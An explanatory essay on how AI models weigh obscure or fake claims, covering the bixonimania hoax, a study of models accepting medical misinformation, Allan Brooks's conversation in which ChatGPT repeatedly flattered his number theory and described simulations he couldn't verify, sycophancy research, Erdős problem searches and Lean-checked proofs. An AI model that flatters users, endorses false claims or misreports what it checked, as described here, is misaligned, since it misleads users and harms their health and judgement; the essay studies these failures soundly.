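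Other chatbots became more cautious but were still wrong. La Nación reports that Copilot described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both descriptions would suit a real, newly discovered disease, and "not yet" suggests that recognition is coming. Users need to know how likely the disease is to exist, and the chatbots should have said that the probability was close to zero.

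A Google spokesperson said the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals on sensitive matters such as health. That is good advice for a patient, but a doctor who looked up the disease before April 2026 could have found the article in *Cureus*. OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may well be true overall, but ChatGPT's reversal shows that the improvement was incomplete.

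Chatbots can now identify bixonimania as a hoax much more easily, because a search brings up news stories about it and the disease has its own Wikipedia page. A model that gives the right answer today may only have found one of these, so its answer is poor evidence that it would recognise another invented disease.

### What the experiment lacked

Osmanovic Thunström questioned the chatbots informally, as a demonstration for her students, and didn't include a control group. Her team could have created one by making up several more diseases, posting nothing about them and asking the chatbots the same questions. Models sometimes describe things that don't exist when a user mentions them by name, and the comparison would have shown how often that happens without a planted source.

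The team also didn't compare a version of the claim posted only on a blog with one posted only as a preprint, so the experiment can't show how much the scientific format mattered. It shows that several commercial systems could endorse an obvious fake, but not how often they did, because the published accounts don't give the number of times chatbots rejected the disease.

### False claims in clinical notes and on social media

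Mahmud Omar and colleagues did measure rates, in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes three kinds of material: conversations from social media and public forums, real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation, and 300 invented cases that doctors had checked.

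With neutral wording, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. They accepted between 46% and 47% of those in discharge notes, but only about 9% of those from social media. The researchers had added advice to one note that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to how authoritative the source looks. That is probably part of the explanation, but the claims also differed. Many health myths on social media are familiar, and a model's training data will have included corrections of them. The false recommendation in a discharge note was new, and the rest of the note was accurate. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both a discharge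 note and a forum post.

It is also reasonable to trust a discharge note somewhat more than a stranger's post, because doctors' notes are right more often. The models were wrong to rely on that trust instead of judging the recommendation itself. The bixonimania preprints looked scientific, but they deserved far less trust than a hospital record.

Omar's team also repeated each claim ten times, each time with a different fallacious argument for it. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim or had little effect. Acceptance fell from about 32% to 12% when the prompt said that the claim must be true because everyone believes it. An appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, raised acceptance slightly, to about 35%. Of these two fallacies, the models seem to have detected only the appeal to popularity.

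*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while the worst model accepted nearly 64% of the claims. Larger models tended to do better, but there were exceptions, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether it will catch a false claim.

### Allan Brooks and his theory of numbers

A chatbot can also endorse an unpublished theory. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his son showed him a video about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark very insightful.

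Over the next three weeks, Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation. It produced a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects online payments and other communications, and described simulations in which the theory had done so. Brooks wrote to warn government agencies and security experts.

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the story in *The New York Times* that August, after reading the full transcript. Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it had reassured him each time. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at parts of the conversation for the newspaper and found that it mixed precise technical terms with loose, informal meanings, which can make a passage look like mathematics to someone who can't check it.

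Brooks was right to keep asking, but the chatbot would have reassured him whether he was right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot endorses 99% of sound theories and 95% of unsound ones. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04. Even 50 independent endorsements would multiply the odds by only about 8, so a theory that started with a one in a million chance of being sound would end with about eight in a million. Brooks's 50 reassurances all came from the same conversation, so together they provided little more evidence than one would have.

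Brooks began to doubt the theory when he described it to Gemini, which put the chance that it was real near zero. Starting a new conversation probably helped him more than switching chatbots. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 his conversation with ChatGPT and had them continue it from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

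Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It comes partly from how developers train chatbots. After a chatbot's initial training, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer in each pair. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

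Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and sometimes choose a well-written one over a correct answer. They also asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. The chatbots' comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

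In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Brooks started his conversation after the update was withdrawn, so the withdrawal had not solved the problem.

A long conversation can make a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's claim. A language model writes text that fits what came before, so after hundreds of pages that treat an idea as a great discovery, it is likely to keep treating it as one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran automated classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement. That agreement could result from training, the long conversation or both, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell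 which.

Researchers can measure how often models go along with a false theory in mathematics, because the truth is known. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) changed competition problems so that the statements were false but still looked plausible, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, produced a "proof" 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. The models were more likely to go along with the false statement when they couldn't solve the original problem. Stronger models have come out since the study.

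Some of these failures may come from missed errors rather than sycophancy. A model that misses that a statement is false will try to prove it even if it has no tendency to please the user. The result is the same for the user. This explanation also suggests that models are least reliable on the theories that are hardest for them to check, which probably include most new ones.

### Format and agreement

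Chatbots endorsed bixonimania and chronoarithmics for different reasons. A chatbot that took the fake bixonimania papers seriously wrongly treated their scientific format as evidence, and it could have done so with any user. Brooks had no papers on chronoarithmics, but ChatGPT agreed with him and presented its agreement as an assessment. It might have rated the theory much lower if he had described it as a stranger's.

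Reading the fake papers in full would have exposed bixonimania, but it wouldn't have helped Brooks, because ChatGPT already had the full text of his theory. He needed a judgement from a model that hadn't been told whose theory it was. A user can get closer to this by opening a new conversation and presenting the idea without naming an author or giving an opinion of it. Attributing the idea to a rival is worse, because a sycophantic model may then criticise it too harshly.

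Some claims can also be tested in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Much of the encryption used in 2025 relied on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Brooks could have asked a friend to multiply two such primes and give him only the product. If he had used his theory to find the primes, anyone could have confirmed the result by multiplying them. ChatGPT's report of a successful simulation was no substitute for this test, because Brooks couldn't check that the simulation had run.

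The two mistakes can also combine. After a chatbot praises a user's theory, the user can ask it to write the theory up as a paper, with an abstract and references, and then post the paper on a preprint server. The next chatbot to find the paper will encounter a scientific format and may not be able to tell that only another chatbot has reviewed it.

The user with back pain could run into both problems in a single question. If she writes that she has found a wonderful method and attaches the inventor's manual, the model could be swayed both by the impressive document and by her hope that it is right. It should give the manual's claims the same credence as it would if she had called the method a swindle.

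A chatbot that rejected every amateur theory would have protected Brooks, but it would also reject the correct proofs that a few people outside universities post.

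## Obscure papers and unrefereed proofs in mathematics

A correct proof stays correct however few people read it, and a skilled reader can confirm it from the text alone. This makes mathematics a good place to see how well models judge obscure work, since someone can usually check whether the models were right.

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems, scattered across articles and letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" roughly means at least one professional searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on an Erdős problem before learning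 that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

### Solutions that mathematicians had lost

In October 2025, Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, a screenshot of problem 339, which Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in 1980. About 700 later works cite their 100-page paper, which contains many other problems, so finding the work that solves this one would take a person a very long time. GPT-5 Pro identified a solution from about 20 years ago on its first attempt.

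Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 about every problem marked open, telling it to look for a solution even so. In all, it found published solutions to ten problems (for one, only the second of two parts) and notable partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. GPT-4o, working from memory, had mostly named famous papers. A paper's fame mattered much less for GPT-5, which could search and was looking for the answer to a precise question.

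Problem 515 concerns an integral along a path in the complex plane. Three mathematicians settled it in 1984 by proving a more general result, but their paper doesn't mention Erdős or his problem and uses different vocabulary, so a keyword search would have been unlikely to find it. The result answers the question only if the paper's definition of a "subharmonic" function allows the function to equal minus infinity at some points, so Sawhney and Sellke had to check the definition as well as the theorem.

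Problem 1043 is to determine whether every region of the plane defined by a certain kind of polynomial casts a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Erdős and two colleagues posed it in 1958, and in 1961 Christian Pommerenke showed that the answer is no, using a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. But his answer is in a brief remark between two theorems, and it was overlooked even in a published review of the paper. Most of the argument is in Pommerenke's 1959 paper, which is in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

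### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

The first public description was accurate. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks were his) by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence. Weil deleted his post, and Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao explained that GPT-5 had only found published results, according to heise's *Creative solution*.

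Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published solutions, and it had supplied the references, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

In another case, GPT-5 did fail to credit a source. Two computer scientists asked it a question about error-correcting codes that they thought nobody had answered. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof, but Noga Alon had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. In a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper. A model can reproduce a published result without citing its source, and a user may mistake the result for a new one.

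### Later searches and what they missed

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a system called Aletheia on the 700 problems still marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that Aletheia considered 212 of its answers potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
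| Correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found a published solution. For another four, it worked out a solution and people then found an earlier one. The remaining four solutions seem to be new, though there were once nine in this group, before experts located more old papers. Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution was already published than whether it was correct. The answer to problem 1089, for instance, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

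GPT-5 found published solutions for about 1.4% of the open problems, and Aletheia for 0.7%. Most of the problems probably have no published solution, so these are not success rates in the usual sense. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs.

The nine old solutions that turned up around Aletheia's search give a rough idea of how much GPT-5 had missed. If all nine problems were on the list in October, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 19 existing solutions. Mathematicians now post failed AI searches on Bloom's site as what Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no solution exists in print, but if a search detects about half of existing solutions, its failure should only halve the odds that there is one. Newer models may miss fewer, but the same caution applies when a model searches for Russian trials and finds none.

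Two AI enthusiasts overlooked a relevant paper that Christmas. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), one of them, Kevin Barreto, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, but within hours another user pointed to a solution that Erdős had published in 1977. Carefully chosen lists can also include problems that have already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of group theory problems begun in the Soviet Union, because the answer was already in the literature.

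Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Elsewhere, models have done worse at judging whether a paper settles a question. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) describes an automated system that read papers on open problems in database research and AI. The system judged 34 times that a paper refuted a database problem, and it was wrong every time. For AI problems, 8 of 32 such judgments were right on a lenient reading and none on a strict one. An Erdős problem usually has a definite answer that a reader can compare with a theorem, unlike a question such as "Can this kind of database be made faster?"

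### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

By 2026, models were also solving problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on a personal website announcing a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size must stay close to its expected value.

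Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had no journal, referees, citations or even a paper. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People also claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yet the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

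### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof includes every step, even those that journal proofs leave for experts to fill in. Even 2 + 2 = 4 becomes a chain of small steps: 2 is the number after 1, adding 2 means moving to the next number twice, and so on. A computer program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule.

Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only a small component, the kernel, has to be trustworthy. A person or an AI can build a proof by any method, including guesswork, and the kernel then checks the finished proof. Claude's help in finding the proof therefore doesn't affect the check.

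The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. The remedy is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share the same bug. For the Riemann proof, volunteers used checkers written in several programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

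Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel and that an independent kernel found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein also published the scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

### What people must still check

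A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and get a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any proof of it. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof could then pass every check without proving the intended theorem.

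Alpöge's proof avoided this danger because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Other releases need more work. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code that Xena counts, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

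A proof can also be checked without anybody understanding it. In the Riemann case, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. The day after the certification, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof that still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions, which the Lean code was supposed to cover.

### Why the author's standing hardly matters

Suppose that an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and an established number theorist's has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Suppose also that an expert who skims a proof is 20 times as likely to approve a correct proof as a wrong one, and that a set of independent checkers, using a vetted statement of the conjecture, is a billion times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one. These numbers are only illustrative.

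| | Amateur | Number theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| After the expert approves | 0.002% | 2% |
| After the checkers accept it | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The number theorist's standing multiplies the odds by about 1,000 in every row, but in the last row this changes the credence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic's commercial interest in showing off Claude matters just as little, because the checkers would return the same result no matter who posted the code.

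An author's standing can still affect whether a proof gets checked. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within about a day, but an unknown author with 17 million lines would probably have waited longer.

Shorter proofs take much less work to check, and authors can now check their own. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's models produced the Fermat proof in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. An author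 without a university post can therefore submit a proof that has already passed a checker. Allan Brooks would probably have got stuck before that point, when he had to define precisely what it means for a number to change over time.

### Empirical claims have no proof checker

A proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, while a clinical trial report only describes evidence found in patients and laboratory records. A reader can confirm that the report's percentages add up, but not that the doctors assigned patients at random.

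Even very good reasoning can't close this gap. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes an immunologist who showed GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure on how a sugar-like compound affects immune cells. One of several possible explanations GPT-5 Pro offered was that the compound disrupted how cells attach sugars to proteins, and didn't only starve the cells of energy. To separate these two effects, it proposed adding mannose, a sugar that would repair only the first. The laboratory had already done that experiment, and mannose had almost completely reversed the compound's effect. (It had also described the experiment in a preprint, so GPT-5 Pro may have known the answer.) GPT-5 Pro called the disruption the main cause only after the immunologist showed it these results. Without the experiment, that explanation would have remained one plausible guess among several.

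The nearest substitutes for a proof checker each test part of an empirical claim:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Mistakes in calculating the results | Bad data or a poor choice of analysis |
| Reanalysing the data | Results that depend on one particular analysis | Data that someone recorded wrongly or made up |
| Replication | Flukes, and errors or fraud in the original data | Flaws that both studies share |

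Replication is the most informative of these, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof checker's verdict. If a new study succeeds for 80% of real effects and 5% of false ones, a success has a likelihood ratio of 16, which would raise a credence of 10% to 64% but a credence of 1% to only 14%. The conclusion still depends heavily on the reader's initial credence, so other evidence about the research also matters.

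The Russian papers on back pain may come with no code or data, and perhaps nobody has tried to replicate them, but a model can still check some of their arithmetic. Suppose a paper reports that 14 patients rated their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and that the average was 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 48 gives an average of 3.43 and a total of 49 gives 3.50, so an average of 3.45 is impossible. The cause may be only a misprint or a patient who dropped out, but the model has found a specific error to ask the institute about, without knowing who wrote the paper or how many people cite it.

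## How a model can decide how much weight to give such work

A model can rely on a proof checker for most of its assessment of a proof, but it has to assess the back-pain method itself. It can do this in six steps: state the exact claim, choose a base rate, consider what its search could have found, assess the methods, look for independent tests, and give a credence and what would change it. The numbers that illustrate these steps are guesses, and a model would need its own for a real case.

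### The claim and its base rate

"Does it work?" can mean several things. Most people who try the stimulation will probably feel better within weeks, because people tend to look for a new treatment when their pain is at its worst, and it usually eases after that. The user wants to know whether the stimulation itself helps. A trial could settle a claim such as "after three months, patients who had the stimulation report less pain than patients who had a sham device". A model can reasonably be 90% sure that patients improve and only 20% sure that the current contributes to the improvement. If the inventor's manual also promises relief from asthma and insomnia, the model should estimate the probability of each of those claims separately.

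The base rate depends on which other claims the model groups this one with. It could group it with new physical treatments for chronic pain, with electrical treatments, or with Soviet treatments that someone later tested. These groups would have different base rates, some of which nobody has calculated, so a model should try several groups and see how much its final answer changes. The rates might, for example, range from 10% to 30%, with 20% in the middle.

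If the model starts from the success rate of little-known treatments, it should not mark the method down again for being obscure, because that rate already reflects their obscurity. It also should not use a success rate from a different kind of work. About half of the social science papers in the SCORE programme replicated, but they had passed peer review at established journals, and an inventor's manual has not.

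### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that other teams have published a positive test of 40% of the treatments that work and 10% of those that don't. The model searches for such a test and finds none. How much that matters depends on how many of the existing tests the search would have found:

| Share of existing tests the search would find | Likelihood ratio of finding none | A credence of 20% becomes |
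|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 20% |

The last row might describe a search for Russian studies with English keywords. A model that ran only that search would not have grounds to tell the user "there is no independent evidence," because English keywords can miss studies written in Russian.

The model can use the dozen Russian papers the user knows of to estimate what share of the relevant papers its search finds. If it searches without using her references and finds only three of the twelve, it would probably miss most independent tests too. The estimate is rough, because another institute may have published in a journal that is easier or harder to find.

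Since November 2026, developers have been able to let OpenAI's models search a dedicated index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This may well turn up better trials than a general web search. But a model can't tell what an empty result from such an index means unless it knows which languages and journals the index covers.

### The value of a missing citation

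Suppose the model learns that no English-language paper cites one of the Russian trials. If 95% of sound Russian-language papers and 99% of unsound ones have no English citations, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. Now suppose that 40% of sound English papers of the same age and 80% of unsound ones have no citations. The ratio for an uncited English paper is then 0.5.

| | Russian paper | English paper |
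|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if nobody cites it in English | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| A credence of 20% becomes | 19% | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio if somebody does | 5 | 3 |
| A credence of 20% becomes | 56% | 43% |

The same silence reduces the credence of the English paper by nearly half and that of the Russian paper almost not at all. A model that discounts both papers equally is making an arithmetic error, whatever its assessment of Russian science.

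The lower half of the table is less obvious. English citations of Russian papers are rare, so a missing one barely lowers the model's credence, but finding one can raise it a great deal. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the general rule that a small but very probable shift in one direction has to balance a large but improbable shift in the other. The model should still read the citing paper, which may have cited the trial to criticise it.

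The figures are invented, but most changes to them would barely affect the Russian result. If 95% of sound papers have no citations, the ratio can't fall below 0.95, even if every unsound paper has none. The model therefore needs only a rough estimate of the share of sound papers that English-speaking researchers never cite. The English result depends much more on the exact figures. If 60% of the unsound English papers had no citations instead of 80%, the ratio would be 0.67.

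### From the methods to a credence

The model then reads the dozen papers. When almost every trial in a literature is positive, a positive result alone is weak evidence, so the model looks at how the institute ran its trials. It checks whether the institute assigned patients at random and gave the comparison group a convincing sham device, who recorded the pain scores, and what happened to the patients who dropped out.

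The twelve papers aren't independent, so the model should give them one likelihood ratio between them. Suppose that it finds two trials with a sham group, doubts that the patients were really unable to tell, and judges the whole set to be 1.5 times as probable if the method works as if it doesn't. It has searched in Russian and English, estimates that it would have found half of any independent tests, and found none. Starting from 20%, or odds of 0.25:

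0.25 × 1.5 × 0.84 ≈ 0.32

That is a credence of about 24%. The calculation leaves out the missing English citations because they are largely the same evidence as the missing tests, which the model has already counted. A team that tested the method would normally cite the original papers.

With a base rate of 10% the answer would be 12%, and with 30% it would be 35%. The model could tell the user that the chance is about one in four, and that it could defend anything from about one in eight to one in three. It should also say what evidence would change this estimate. Suppose another institute ran a trial with a good sham device, and such trials come out positive for 80% of treatments that work and 10% of those that don't. A positive result would raise the estimate from 24% to about 72%, and a negative one would lower it to about 7%. This is more useful to her than "more research is needed",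 because it tells her which research would help and how much it would matter.

A model can reach any answer by adjusting its guesses, which is a danger particularly if it tends to agree with its user. To guard against this, it can decide how much each kind of study design should count before reading the results. It can also show its guesses, so that a user who thinks 1.5 is too generous can substitute her own figure. She couldn't do this if the model only answered "I'm sceptical", although that answer rests on the same kind of guesses.

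### Does a good argument make its author irrelevant?

The calculation never used the inventor's reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends leaving reputation out in his blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), which compares two scenarios. In the first, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener sensibly puts the geologist's claim at 90% and the teenager's at 10%. In the second, two people explain their claims about physics, so the listener can judge their arguments instead of their authority. One gives detailed arguments with references, and the other takes several leaps of faith.

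"Screens off" is a term from probability theory. It means that once the listener knows the argument, learning about the speaker's standing changes nothing:

P(claim | argument, authority) = P(claim | argument)

If experts are right more often because they tend to have better arguments, someone who has examined an argument no longer needs to rely on expertise as a sign that it is probably good.

The trouble is that the equation holds only for a listener who can assess the argument completely. Suppose that 80% of the papers from a famous institute are sound, compared with 40% from an unknown one. A model checks one paper from each. It passes every sound paper, along with some of the flawed ones:

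| Share of flawed papers that pass the check | Credence in the famous institute's paper | Credence in the unknown institute's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 57% |
| 5% | 99% | 93% |

Screening off is therefore a matter of degree. A weak check leaves a gap of 32 percentage points between the institutes, and a strong one leaves 6. The gap nearly vanishes for a formal proof, but reading alone can't close it for a clinical trial, because the trial report is partly testimony.

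So Yudkowsky is right about reasoning and only partly right about reports of what happened. Only a narrow kind of authority matters for such reports. It would be useful to know whether this institute keeps honest records and whether other teams have confirmed its earlier findings. An h-index is weak evidence of either, so a model that can't inspect the records learns little by using citation counts instead.

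### Should a model defer to the experts?

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who trust experts. Allan Brooks would have avoided losing three weeks if he had trusted experts. The argument applies even to the strongest models. They have proved theorems that experts could not, but they have never treated patients. Doctors who treat back pain have seen many promising devices come and go, and much of what they learned was never published.

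Deferring to specialists works well when they have examined a claim and mostly agree, but they usually haven't examined obscure work. The lack of a consensus that a method works is easily confused with a consensus that it doesn't. Pain specialists who have never heard of a method, for example, can't have rejected it, so their silence gives a model little more reason to doubt it than a missing citation does.

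Agreement is also weak evidence if it comes from people who would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as Soviet biologists did with Lysenko. Alvin Goldman made this point about a leader's followers in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), and it applies less strongly to the inventor's students.

Experts may still agree on something closely related to the claim. If the manual attributes the effect to a current too weak to trigger any nerve, much well-tested physiology counts against that explanation, even though no physiologist has read the manual. The method could still help for some other reason, so the model should lower its confidence in the explanation more than its confidence in the benefit.

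The number of people a mistake could affect is a reason to defer to the consensus, and it applies far more to models than to people. A doctor who wrongly departs from the consensus affects a few hundred patients, but a popular model may repeat the same mistake to millions. This is a good reason for a model to report what specialists believe, if they have a view, separately from its own assessment of the evidence, so that a user who would rather follow the specialists can do so.

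### Is it unjust to discount a speaker?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that listeners wrong a speaker when prejudice about who she is makes them believe her less. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts although the evidence clears him. A model that gives a trial less weight because its authors are Russian seems to do something similar, and it could do so to every Russian author whose work users ask about.

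The best reply is that there is sometimes evidence for giving work less weight. Vickers and colleagues, for example, found that nearly all Russian and Soviet trials reported positive results. Fricker can accept this reply because she objects to prejudice, not to honest mistakes or well-founded doubts.

Although the discount on Russian research is accurate on average, it is still unfair to a careful Russian researcher, who loses credibility because of what other people published. The model owes it to her to read her paper. The discount stands in for facts the model doesn't have, such as whether she concealed the allocation or published her failures, and it should shrink as the model learns them. If the model checks all this and still applies the same discount, the discount has become a prejudice, even if it was originally based on statistics.

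Fricker wants listeners who suspect themselves of prejudice to correct for it by giving the speaker more credibility than they were first inclined to. This is hard for a model to do because nobody knows how large the correction should be, and too large a correction would amplify unsound work. In Jinadu's experiment, telling models to disregard prestige had little effect unless the instruction was strict. It is safer to remove the names before the model assesses the methods, so that the model has nothing to correct for. The model can then look at the names and decide how much they add.

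### A rule that is nearly always right

Most self-published breakthroughs are wrong, but a model shouldn't dismiss them all. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes a security guard who assumes every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because the job is to catch the other 0.1%. An expert who dismisses every strange claim is likewise no help in finding the few that are true.

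Such a rule can also create false confidence. A user who asks three chatbots about the back-pain method and gets three dismissals may think she has three independent judgments. If all three chatbots applied the rule without reading the papers, the second and third dismissals add no evidence to the first.

Zvi Mowshowitz's response, *Rock is Strong*, acknowledges the appeal of the rock, which in some places almost always gives the right answer. Trying to do better can easily make things worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 obscure claims are true. The rock rejects them all and so judges 990 correctly. A model that accepts 8 of the 10 true claims, but also 5% of the false ones (about 50), judges only about 948 correctly, so the rock does better by a simple count of correct answers.

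The model is still far more useful than the rock, because it has narrowed 1,000 claims to about 58, which is few enough to test, and those include 8 of the 10 true ones. It would be wrong to tell users that the 58 are true, since only about 14% of them are. If the model gives each of those a credence of 14% and each of the rest about 0.2%, it neither dismisses nor endorses any claim outright.

This defence works only if the model can tell the claims apart. A model that picked its 58 at random would include, on average, about half a true claim, and users would be better off with the rock. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does better than the rock.

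### The same credence, different advice

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to the claim that a creativity exercise from a self-published manual helps people think of ideas. It assigns the same probability to the claim that an obscure drug controls a serious disease as well as the standard treatment does, with fewer side effects. The user wants to try the exercise, and wants to take the drug instead of the standard treatment.

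The exercise costs an hour. Count that as a loss of 1, and count the benefit as 10 if the exercise works. It is worth trying at any credence above 10%. With the drug, milder side effects might also be worth 10, but if the drug fails, the disease goes untreated, which might count as a loss of 100. The swap makes sense only if

10 × *p* > 100 × (1 − *p*)

which requires a credence *p* above 91%. At 20%, the model should say "go ahead" about the exercise and advise strongly against the swap, without changing its estimate of either claim.

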